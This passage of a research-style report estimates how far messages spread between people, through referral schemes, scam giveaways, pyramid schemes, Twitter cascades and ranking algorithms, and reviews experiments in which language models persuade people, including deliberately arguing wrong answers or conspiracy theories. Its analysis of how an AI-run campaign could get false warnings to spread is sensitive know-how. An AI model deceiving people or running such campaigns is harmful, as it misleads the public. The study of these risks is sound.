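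The team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours and then found all ten balloons in under nine hours. The recruits formed 845 separate trees, the largest with 602 people. Pickard and colleagues give an R of 0.93 if they leave out people who joined on their own and recruited nobody, and 0.80 if they include them. Only the lower figure is useful for a forecast, because nobody knows in advance which of these people will recruit nobody. It also matches a simple count, since all but 845 of the roughly 4,400 people had a recruiter, or about 0.81 recruits per person. The contest ended within days, so the figure might have risen a little if the latest recruits had had more time to bring in others.

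An R of 0.80 means that for each person who joined directly, about four more joined through recruitment. That is far better than the newsletter's result, but the reward wasn't the only difference. The contest was a well-publicised game with a deadline, and about 350,000 people either took part or knew about it and were ready to report a balloon.

Duhaime and colleagues later used the same payment structure for a contest to find ideas for tackling climate change, with $10,000 for the best proposal and $1,000 for whoever had recruited the winner. More than 36,000 people clicked on a referral link, but only about 1,000 created their own. The scheme brought in 351 new members, of whom 309 were recruited directly by existing members or staff and only 42 came through someone new to the project. In *Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020), Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues reviewed ten such public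 challenges and concluded from three of them that social media needs help from mass media.

| Campaign | What people gained by sharing | R |
|---|---|---|
| Cashback service (Gershon and Jiang) | most recently $10 per new customer | 0.22 |
| Newsletter (Iribarren and Moro) | a chance to win a laptop | 0.25 |
| Gun-control petition (Watts and colleagues) | no reward mentioned | 0.58 |
| Hurricane relief appeal (Watts and colleagues) | $1 to charity per participant, up to $25,000 | 0.77 |
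| Balloon search (Pickard and colleagues) | a share of up to $4,000 per balloon | 0.80 |

What counts as a recruit varies between these campaigns, so small differences in their results mean little. But two causes that offered sharers no personal gain did much better than two commercial offers that rewarded them, so what people share probably matters at least as much as what they get for sharing it. None of the campaigns reached an R of 1.

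Rewards also attract cheats, who can make a campaign look more contagious than it is. The cashback company flagged 3.8% of its accounts as fraudulent, and some customers had apparently referred themselves. The balloon team received many false sightings and had to check photographs and compare senders' internet addresses with the locations they reported.

### Prizes that don't exist

Scammers can promise any reward that people will believe because, unlike companies, they don't have to pay for it. *Scammers are peddling a fake Cadbury Christmas giveaway on WhatsApp*, from the British consumer magazine *Which?*, describes a typical case. Visitors to a convincing website answer four questions and then pick from a set of boxes, and they always win on the third attempt. To claim the chocolates, they must share the link with five WhatsApp groups or 20 friends. Africa Check's *Coca-Cola 20th anniversary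 celebration giveaway page scam* describes the same quota on a page that promised 4,000 rand.

The promised prize gives people who would never bother to recommend a chocolate company a motive to do so. The quota sets how many people they write to, whereas newsletter participants chose about three friends each. With 20 recipients, R reaches 1 if 5% of them complete the same step. (The signers of the Iraq petition sent about 20 copies each without any quota.) Victims also have to share before they can find out that there is no prize, so even someone who discovers the fraud a minute later has already passed it on.

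The recipients see a link from a friend and no sign of the scammer. WeLiveSecurity's *Costco 40th anniversary scam targets WhatsApp users* (2022) notes that this makes the offer seem credible. A genuine referral scheme may make recipients suspect the sender's motives, but here they may not learn that sharing is required until they have almost finished the quiz.

Nobody appears to have measured R for these scams. Africa Check found about 90 public posts of the Coca-Cola page, but that count excludes private WhatsApp messages. A forced quota probably also lowers transmissibility, since people who need 20 names will include some who have no interest in the offer. Multiplying the quota of 20 by the newsletter's 8.4%, which gives 1.7, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate R.

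A false prize could also spread a campaign's message without persuading many of the people who receive it. People who share a link to win chocolates may never think about any political claim attached to it.

### Why recruitment runs out

The US Securities and Exchange Commission defines pyramid schemes as frauds in which participants profit almost exclusively by recruiting others. Each participant pays to join and hopes to recover the money from later recruits. People who begin to doubt the scheme after paying still have a financial reason to keep recruiting, so a correction may be less likely to stop them than someone who forwarded a false warning out of concern.

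These schemes usually keep their finances secret, but Kell, Yousaf and colleagues (2021), in *Forsage*, could examine one in full because its transactions were publicly recorded on the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The scheme, also called Forsage, started in January 2020. In one of its two payment systems, a participant had to recruit three people to recover the cost of each level. About 1.04 million accounts joined the original scheme. By January 2021, 88% of them had lost money, and the most successful 1,000 had taken half of all the profits.

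Most participants have to lose. As in any finished cascade, the average number of recruits per person is just below 1, so if breaking even takes three recruits, at most a third of participants can break even. For everyone to succeed, as promoters promise, R would have to stay at 3. Starting from one person, the twenty-first round would then need about 10.5 billion new recruits, more people than there are on Earth.

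Real schemes run short of recruits much earlier. Forsage gained an average of 1,659 new accounts a day in April 2020, 3,653 in May and 8,272 in June. The average rose more slowly in July, to 10,798, then fell to 4,987 in August. The doubling in spring may mean that R was above 1 for a time, though it could also reflect heavy promotion. Kell and colleagues found hundreds of YouTube channels advertising the scheme, and a detection tool classified about 47% of the tweets they collected about Forsage as coming from likely bots.

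Forsage's following was concentrated in a few national communities, where people who were willing to join would have had fewer and fewer friends left to recruit, even though most of the world had never joined. A copy of the scheme on another cryptocurrency network, launched in late July, may also have drawn some people away. Forsage's creators launched a new version on Ethereum in January 2021, but 97.5% of its 17,560 users had already taken part in the original, so it mostly collected more money from the same people.

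Victims of fake giveaways give up less at the sharing stage, which makes the giveaways easier to restart. VCPost's *Fake Cadbury Christmas Giveaway* (2025) describes scammers keeping the same survey and sharing requirement but changing the brand and prize to suit a new audience. An old brand can also work again. Snopes' *Is Cadbury Giving Away Hampers of Chocolate?* dates one Cadbury version to at least November 2020, and a similar offer was still circulating five years later.

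## How far do posts travel from person to person on social platforms?

Unlike chain letters and referral offers, most posts on social platforms don't ask people to pass them on. Platform data also include the many posts that nobody shared. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) tracked about 1.2 billion Twitter posts from July 2011 to June 2012 that linked to popular news, video, image and petition sites.

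To work out who got a link from whom, the researchers looked at the accounts each user followed. If any of those accounts had already posted the link, they treated the one that posted it most recently as the source, unless the tweet credited somebody else. If none had, the user counted as the start of a new cascade. They estimate that this identifies the right source about 95% of the time. A link that travelled by email and then reappeared on Twitter would count as a new start, so the method misses some person-to-person spread. However, they got similar results for long hashtags, which people were unlikely to pass on outside Twitter.

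The average cascade had 1.3 people, including the one who started it, so ten original posts led to about three reposts. About 99% of all posts came from people who started a cascade or got the link directly from someone who did. One cascade in 4,000 reached 100 people, and roughly one in 100,000 reached 1,000.

### Broadcasts and chains

A cascade of 1,000 people can form in very different ways. In a *broadcast*, many people get the message directly from one source, as when 999 fans repost a singer's video. At the other extreme, each person passes it to only one or two others and the cascade grows over many steps. Goel and colleagues measure the difference with *structural virality*, the average distance between pairs of people in the cascade:

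structural virality = (sum of dᵢⱼ over all pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Here n is the number of people, dᵢⱼ is the number of steps between persons i and j, and n(n − 1) / 2 is the number of pairs.

Suppose Maria posts the false water warning and four friends repost it directly from her. Each friend is one step from Maria and two steps from the other friends. That makes four pairs at distance 1 and six at distance 2, so the structural virality is 16/10, or 1.6. If the warning instead passes down a line of five people, it is 2.0. The gap widens quickly with size. For 100 people, a broadcast scores 1.98 and a line scores 33.7. A pure broadcast never reaches 2, however large it is. (Counting the steps to the most distant person would be simpler, but one long chain attached to a huge broadcast would then make the whole cascade look viral.)

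The median score for images and videos was below 3, even among cascades with 10,000 reposts or more. For petitions it was between 7 and 8, about the score of a branching tree three or four steps deep. For news stories it was about 3 in cascades of 100 people and below 8 in the largest. Cascades of the same size varied enormously, and the correlation between size and structure was only 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and practically zero for images and videos.

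Goel and colleagues suspect that petitions spread in more steps because few accounts with large followings post them. The Iraq petition fits this explanation, since no celebrity broadcast it. A deceptive political appeal is probably more like a petition than a singer's photo, so it may also depend more on ordinary people to spread it. But petitions were by far the rarest of the four kinds of content, so their longer chains of sharing hardly affect the overall average.

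### Why one value of R doesn't fit

An average size of 1.3 corresponds to an R of about 0.23, because 1 / (1 − 0.23) = 1.3. If R were the same at every step, about 5% of all posts (R²) would come from people beyond the first step, but the actual share was about 1%. Both averages fit if each original post led to about 0.29 direct reposts and each of those led to about 0.04 more. Because the published figures are rounded, the 0.04 could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.08.

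Part of the drop is probably because news organisations and celebrities start cascades by posting to huge audiences, while most people who repost them have ordinary followings. If one original post in a thousand gets 290 direct reposts and the other 999 get none, the average is still 0.29.

Overlap between audiences also lowers R at later steps, because a tweet appeared only once in a user's timeline, even if several accounts the user followed had retweeted it. People's influence on each other may also fade. Liang (2021) argues in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades* that it weakens with each step, while similarity between connected users explains more of the later retweets.

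Later rounds of the referral campaigns did better than the first. But participants in those campaigns chose whom to tell, whereas a retweet goes to all of a person's followers.

Posts don't always spread less well at later steps, though. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, compared seven online services and kinds of content. The table shows the share of people they found beyond the first step alongside the share that a constant R would produce, calculated from the average cascade size.

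| What people did | Average cascade size | Beyond first step, constant R | Beyond first step, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted a kind act (Yahoo! Kindness) | 1.2 | 3% | 1% |
| Started a shared video session (Zync) | 1.4 | 8% | 4% |
| Played an online game (The Secretary Game) | 1.2 | 3% | 3% |
| Posted a news story on Twitter | 1.2 | 3% | 2% |
| Posted a YouTube video on Twitter | 1.1 | 1% | 4% |
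| Used a Facebook app about friends' politics (Friend Sense) | 1.4 | 8% | 6% |
| Bought internet phone credit (Yahoo! Voice) | 1.2 | 3% | 6% |

In later steps, Yahoo! Kindness and Zync clearly spread less than expected, while Twitter videos and Yahoo! Voice spread more. Some of that extra spread may be coincidence, since two friends can buy the same service without either influencing the other. But the Twitter videos are a good reason not to treat 0.04 as a constant. Still, all seven spread little overall. Between 73% and 96% of starters recruited nobody, and at most 6% of participants were more than one step from a starter.

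Posts on heated political topics can spread much further. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson and colleagues traced tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage. After the first step, each retweet led to an average of 0.46 more, and this average stayed fairly steady over several steps. They left out tweets that nobody retweeted, which inflates R for the first step but not for later ones. In a second sample, of tweets with web links, the average was 0.90, but the sampling favoured links that had spread widely. For a political campaign, 0.46 is probably a better guide to the later steps than 0.04. At that rate, 1,000 direct reposts would still lead to only about 1,850 in total.

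### What highly connected accounts do to the threshold

On Twitter, some users had a few dozen followers and others had tens of millions. Suppose we estimate R for an average user by multiplying the average number of contacts, k, by the chance that each contact passes the message on. For a disease on a random network, Goel and colleagues give the value at which large outbreaks become possible as

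threshold = 1 / (1 + (σ / k)²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the number of contacts. If everyone has the same number, σ is zero and the threshold is 1. If σ is three times the average, the threshold falls to 0.1.

This happens because well-connected people are more likely to receive a message and can pass it to more people. In the second case, the average spreader has about ten times as many contacts as the average user. At the threshold, each spreader still produces one new spreader on average, so an estimate based on average users would be too low by a factor of ten.

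Goel and colleagues simulated this kind of spread among 25 million users, about a billion times for each combination of settings. The simulation matched Twitter best when R was about 0.5 for an average user. Although every message was equally contagious, about one in a thousand reached 100 people, mostly through chance contact with a highly connected account. The simulated cascades varied less in structure than the real ones. An R of 0.5 is also too high for a typical post, because it implies an average cascade of at least 1.5 people, and the real average was 1.3. The simulation is more useful for showing that large cascades don't require exceptional messages than for estimating R.

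Highly connected accounts may matter less than the threshold formula suggests. Gleeson and colleagues compared two models of retweeting. In the first, everyone is equally likely to retweet what they see. In the second, which reflects limited attention, the chance halves when a user follows twice as many accounts. The second model fitted their data better. It implies that well-connected users see more messages but retweet a smaller share of them, so the two effects cancel out and the threshold for an average user returns to 1.

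A single large account can still reach many people without anyone resharing its post. In two of the four largest cascades that Goel, Watts and Goldstein found, almost everyone got the link directly from one user with a very large following. Two of the four involved the same new Justin Bieber video, which also had plenty of publicity elsewhere.

### Do false stories spread differently?

Most of the posts in these datasets weren't deceptive. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) covers about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, all about claims that fact-checkers had investigated. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They never spread more than ten steps from the original tweet,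 while some false ones reached nineteen.

People who spread false stories had fewer followers than people who spread true ones and were less active on Twitter, so large accounts don't explain the difference. Automated accounts don't explain it either, since they sped up both kinds of story about equally. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories were more novel and drew more expressions of surprise and disgust, but they don't claim that novelty caused the sharing. Retweets don't show what people believed, so the people who spread false stories include some who knew they were false.

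The absolute sizes of these cascades are a poor guide to how far a typical falsehood spreads. They averaged about 36 tweets each, compared with 1.3 in the broader Twitter data. The researchers had found them through replies that linked to fact-checking sites, so somebody had already thought each claim worth checking. To test whether this affected the comparison between true and false stories, they had students check a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined. The differences between true and false stories were nearly identical in both samples.

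An earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours, which Vosoughi and colleagues discuss, found little difference in depth between true and false rumours, and more shares per rumour for true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues consider it less conclusive because it was smaller and predated much of the rise in false news. It is still a reason to be cautious about applying the Twitter result to every platform.

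Vosoughi and colleagues estimate that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after controlling for the original poster's followers, activity and other characteristics. If that means λ is 1.7 times as high for false stories, an R of 0.25 becomes 0.43, and the average cascade grows from 1.3 people to about 1.7. An R of 0.5 becomes 0.85, and the average cascade grows from 2 people to almost 7.

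Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the same data and reached a similar view. False cascades were deeper and broader than true ones, but these differences almost entirely disappeared when they compared cascades of equal size. False news seems to be more contagious than true news but to spread in much the same way. However, the differences in structure between cascades of petitions, news, images and videos remained after they controlled for size.

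A platform therefore can't identify a false story from the shape of its cascade. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander says that restraining large accounts or flagging long chains would slow true and false news equally. He prefers measures that make people less likely to share false stories in particular, such as prompting them to think about accuracy first.

### When the platform picks the audience

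All the Twitter results above are historical. At the time of the 2011 and 2012 data, users' timelines contained posts that the accounts they followed had written or retweeted. Platforms now choose much more of what people see. According to SpaceDaily, a US judge found in 2025 that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Tech Policy Press quotes the judge describing people scrolling through AI-recommended content and sharing it in private messages. Much of the person-to-person spread may therefore have moved to private messages, which researchers can't easily observe.

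The main feed on X (formerly Twitter) also includes posts from accounts that users don't follow. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the version whose code X published in 2023. For each request, it collected about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user didn't follow. It predicted how likely the user was to reply to, retweet or like each post, then ranked the posts by a weighted sum of these predictions. X changed the prediction model and some of the weights in 2026 but still uses a weighted sum.

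In a feed like this, Tom's repost shows the warning to his followers and may also lead the system to show it to strangers. If a stranger then reposts it, a diagram of the cascade will probably connect that person directly to Maria. The spread will look like a broadcast, even though Tom helped cause it. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that X, Bluesky and similar platforms credit every reshare to the original poster, so researchers have to infer the path, and there is more room for error in larger cascades. Researchers still infer these paths, for instance in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), but low structural virality is now weaker evidence that ordinary sharers didn't matter.

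The formula R = λ × r is also harder to apply, because the person sharing a post no longer determines how many people see it. Even λ depends partly on the platform. *Paper Skygest* (2026) found that users of an academic feed on Bluesky were much more likely to like or repost items near the top.

Recommendation algorithms probably make the reach of posts more unequal. In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) simulated several kinds of platform with two feeds, one showing the newest posts first and the other the most popular. On a network like Twitter's, ranking by popularity cut the share of posts that anyone saw from 7.5% to 3.5%, but raised the average number of viewers for those posts from 43 to 180. On a platform like TikTok, where any post can reach anyone, the share fell from 16.9%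 to 0.2%, and a few early posts took nearly all the attention. The quality of those few posts varied almost at random from one run to the next. The simulated feeds weren't personalised as real ones are, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

Li and Gao also used a simulation, calibrated with posts about the 2024 US election. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% for unreliable sources and 46% for reliable ones. A score that adds up the different kinds of engagement lets many quick likes and retweets make up for a lack of replies. Changing the weights in that score did little to help and sometimes made things worse. When the system instead held back posts until it predicted enough replies and quotes, unreliable sources lost exposure and overall engagement did not fall. That result may not hold against an AI-run campaign, since automated accounts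 can write replies too.

### Rare large cascades and repeated attempts

An operator who can publish huge numbers of messages at little cost might not care that the average post doesn't spread, as long as one spreads widely. The table applies the 2011 and 2012 Twitter odds to this strategy, assuming that each post succeeds or fails independently.

| Original posts | Expected reposts | Chance of at least one cascade of 100 people | Chance of at least one of 1,000 |
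|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 22% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 92% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | over 99% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

Posting many times makes a large cascade likely, but total reposts grow only in proportion to the number of posts, because the average of 1.3 already includes the rare large cascades. With 100,000 posts, the operator can expect about one cascade of at least 1,000 people, but a cascade of 1,000 would account for only about 3% of the expected reposts.

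A new automated account would probably face worse odds, because the Twitter data include celebrities and major news organisations. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) compared posts with identical text and similar ages in Bluesky's custom feeds. In 33% of the matched sets, one copy made the feed's top 50 while another didn't. Accounts new to a feed got less exposure, and even those with more followers than a competing account lost 74% of direct comparisons. Since identical posts can get different exposure, repeating a message improves the chance that one copy spreads, but thousands of new accounts would not each have an average chance. Their attempts also wouldn't be independent, because a platform that detects one account may remove the rest.

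Cascade sizes may also understate how far an AI campaign would spread. An AI system might write messages that people share more often than the average link. Cascade size also counts only the people who posted something, so a cascade of three people could reach millions if one of them is famous. Some person-to-person cascades are also large. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) examines 98 of the largest on Facebook, including the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge, in which participants posted a video and nominated specific people to do the same. The effort of taking part slowed the spread, but social pressure not to refuse made people more likely to join.

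Whether the average is the right measure depends on the harm. For a campaign that tries to shift many people's opinions slightly, total reach matters most, and the average predicts it fairly well. Other harms can result from a single post that spreads widely. Vosoughi and colleagues mention a false tweet about Barack Obama being injured in an explosion, which wiped out $130 billion in stock value. For a campaign seeking that kind of effect, the chance of one large cascade matters far more than the average.

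## Does AI persuasion make people pass a message on, and does its effect survive the retelling?

People wrote almost all the messages in the cascades described so far. An AI system can instead answer each person's doubts, which may convince more of them. Whether that makes a message spread further depends on what people do once they are convinced. For unwitting spreaders, transmissibility is the product of two probabilities:

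λ = b × s

Here b is the probability that a recipient comes to believe the message, and s is the probability that a believer passes it on. Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure something close to b. A few ask people whether they would share a claim, but people don't always act on their intentions. Maria may believe the water warning and mean to tell her friends, but never do it.

### How much AI changes what people believe

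*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deception directly. Of its 1,242 American participants, some took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and others tried to influence their answers by text chat. For some quiz takers, the persuader was the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.5. For each question, the persuader had instructions to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won £10 bonuses.

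When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone gave wrong answers 30% of the time, so Claude's deception added about 15 percentage points and human deception about 8. Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank by about a point with each question. The quiz takers knew that their partner's advice might be unhelpful, which probably made them warier than someone who thinks they are chatting with a neighbour.

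It is easier to mislead someone about a trivia question than about a candidate they dislike. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments on voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. David Rand and colleagues had each participant talk to a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them. On a 100-point scale, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Donald Trump, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large. The Star's *Studies* (2025) puts them at up to 10 points among opposition supporters. (A shift of 10 points on this scale doesn't mean that 10% of voters changed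 sides.)

The chatbots relied mainly on facts and figures. When the researchers stopped them from citing any, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a much larger test, with 19 AI models, 707 political issues and almost 77,000 British adults. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

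This reliance on facts made the models less accurate. Overall, 81% of their claims were broadly accurate, but the figure for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to focus on information. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

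More recent models can be more persuasive than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared six models with several groups of people, including professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. AI moved attitudes on British policy issues by about 12.9 points more than a non-political chat did, compared with 8.3 points for the debaters and 4.7 for untrained people. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

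Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

These experiments mostly concerned policy debates in which both sides have a case. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested claims that were mostly false. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by about 13. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to less than 5 points and left the decrease almost unchanged. All the participants started out undecided, so we can infer little from the results about convinced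 sceptics. But the participants were fairly similar to Maria, who had no particular view of her tap water before the AI system told her it was unsafe.

### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect fades. One month after the British experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. About a third of the shift among voters persisted when researchers contacted them again weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. In the 2026 comparison with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after five to ten months. Among the people who answered the second survey, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

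The effect on attitudes probably fades quickly at first and much more slowly later. If it kept shrinking by 60% every month, far less than 1% would be left after ten months, but the follow-up found about 14%. The exact curve is uncertain because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and issues.

Fading belief may not limit a message's spread much if people pass it on quickly. Most people who forwarded the newsletter offer did so within hours or days. Someone who forwards a warning that quickly needs to believe it only briefly, and the message keeps spreading after the first believer has lost interest. But if a recipient waits several weeks, they may have lost much of their conviction before they decide whether to tell anyone.

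A correction can reduce belief much faster than forgetting does. After participants heard GPT-4o argue for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told them that it had probably misled them and had an AI rebut its false claims in a second conversation. Among participants who had first talked to a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. But this correction came within minutes and addressed the exact claims each person had heard. The water company could not easily do the same for Tom, because only he and Maria know what she told him.

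### From believing to sharing

AI can change what people do as well as what they believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants could then sign with their own name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

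A large effect on belief is a poor basis for predicting what people will do. The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most petition signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

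Signing is also much easier than spreading a message. Unlike the signers of the Iraq chain letter, participants in the AI experiment only filled in a form, and nobody they knew had to hear about it. People can also donate without telling anyone they know. In another experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, people gave an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to AI than after an unrelated chat, compared with about 7 pence more after talking to professional canvassers. The researchers detected neither effect when they offered a new bonus four and a half months later.

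The closest test of sharing is the last of the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, with 1,272 participants and four newer models. Before and after the conversation, each participant wrote a social media post about their chosen theory and rated how likely they were to share it publicly. The table shows the results for models instructed to argue for the theory. The last column counts people who wrote a post supporting the theory and rated their chance of sharing it above 50%.

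| Model | Change in belief (100-point scale) | Change in share of people likely to post in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, contrary to its instructions. The other three models produced large increases in belief, but none of the increases in willingness to post was statistically significant. Arguing against a theory had a far larger effect on willingness to post. Across all four models, the share of people likely to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share likely to post against it rose by 22.2.

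Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. That is plausible, but AI persuasion may still affect sharing. Each row of the table covers about 160 people, too few to detect a modest change reliably. An increase of eight points would also be very large for this subject, since only 8.4% of recipients in the newsletter campaigns forwarded the offer.

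People may also be readier to send five friends a private warning about their water than to publicly endorse a conspiracy theory. The warning feels considerate and risks little embarrassment, whereas a public endorsement is embarrassing if the theory turns out to be wrong. But people who say they would probably post something often won't.

No published experiment appears to have measured whether people persuaded by an AI system actually passed its message on. One reason is ethical. Costello and colleagues used imaginary posts because they didn't want to cause people to spread conspiracy theories. Another reason is habit. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most studies in the field treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude and measure it with surveys before and after a conversation.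 As a result, there are many good estimates of b for AI but none of s.

### What reaches the friend

Maria can't usefully forward a ten-minute conversation to Tom. She might send him a screenshot or a link, or tell him about it in her own words, but each of these leaves something out.

The British experiments of 2025 give a rough idea of how much of a conversation's persuasive effect a screenshot could retain. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by an AI model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the written message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the written messages had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A screenshot would probably persuade less than these messages did, because it shows only part of an exchange with someone else. Losing the personal tailoring should matter little, since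 tailoring added so little to the effect.

A summary in Maria's own words loses more of the content. In the 2026 comparison, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the debaters made about three before their coaching. Maria might remember one or two. But persuasion falls much less than the number of claims does. The debaters made about a twelfth as many claims as AI and still had almost two-thirds of its effect. Untrained people had more than a third.

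People can pass on an article without any such loss, provided that the recipient opens it. Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) reports an experiment with GPT-3, now a very old model. About a quarter of people agreed with a set of propaganda claims about foreign policy without reading anything on the subject. Agreement rose to 43% among people who read an article by GPT-3 and 47% among those who read real, human-written propaganda. Most readers probably knew little about these subjects, so articles on more familiar ones might have less effect.

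Experiments on retelling show more precisely what people leave out, although none of the messages came from a conversation with AI. In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) had people read a political news article and then write to somebody else about it. In a second experiment, other people read either an original article or one of these messages, and those who read a message learned less on average. Messages from well-informed people who shared the reader's politics taught as many facts as the article did, but their readers still came away with different opinions of what they had read than people who read the article.

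Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, followed a message over more steps, through chains of ten people. The first person read about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent and told the second, who told the third, and so on. The message became shorter and less accurate, and its final versions differed widely between chains. People passed on their sense of the danger more faithfully than the facts, because they changed the message to fit what they already thought. In computer simulations of this process, small initial biases became more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

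This may be a fairly good outcome for an operator spreading a false warning. After the water warning has passed through several people, any invented measurements have probably disappeared, but a worried group of friends may be as alarmed as Maria was. A group that trusts the water company would be more likely to retell it as a silly rumour. Retelling should do more damage to a campaign that depends on a detailed argument. However, participants in both retelling experiments passed the message on because the researchers asked them to, so the results show how a message changes but not how often people would bother to repeat it.

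### What a friend's trust adds

Tom may take Maria's word for something he would doubt if a stranger said it. The AI experiments can't show how much this matters, because all the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that messages between friends can be unusually effective and that AI's advantage may not extend to people whom the audience already trusts. (Tom also doesn't know that an AI system was involved, but this probably adds little, since labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive.)

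Field experiments on voting give some idea of how strongly people influence the people they live with. Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, sent canvassers to American households with two registered voters. The person who answered the door heard either an appeal to vote or, for comparison, an appeal to recycle. The appeal to vote raised turnout by about ten percentage points among those who answered and by about six among the other voters in their households, so about 60% of the effect passed from one person to the other.

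Sixty percent is a lot for a message the second person never heard from the canvasser, but two people who live together can remind each other about an election all day or walk to the polling station together. Friends who exchange occasional messages probably pass on less. The appeal also asked for something most people already approve of, and it didn't require the second person to believe a new factual claim.

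In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) measured the influence of friends on a far larger scale. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed nearly all of its adult American users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. A small group saw the reminder without the pictures, and another saw no reminder. The reminder alone had no detectable effect on turnout. The researchers estimate that the version with pictures produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 indirectly, as people who saw it influenced their friends. Nearly all of this influence passed between close friends.

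In Nickerson's experiment the effect shrank at the second step, while on Facebook it grew more than fourfold. The results differ mainly because Nickerson counted one other person per household, while Bond and colleagues added up the effects on many friends. If two friends each received 60% of the original effect, their combined change would be larger than the first person's. The effect on any single Facebook user was a fraction of a percentage point, so the totals are quite uncertain.

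Neither ratio is a reproduction number. Nearly every Facebook user had already seen the reminder, so friends mostly reinforced the message instead of carrying it to new people. The number of extra votes also doesn't show how many of the extra voters then persuaded someone else.

### A worked example

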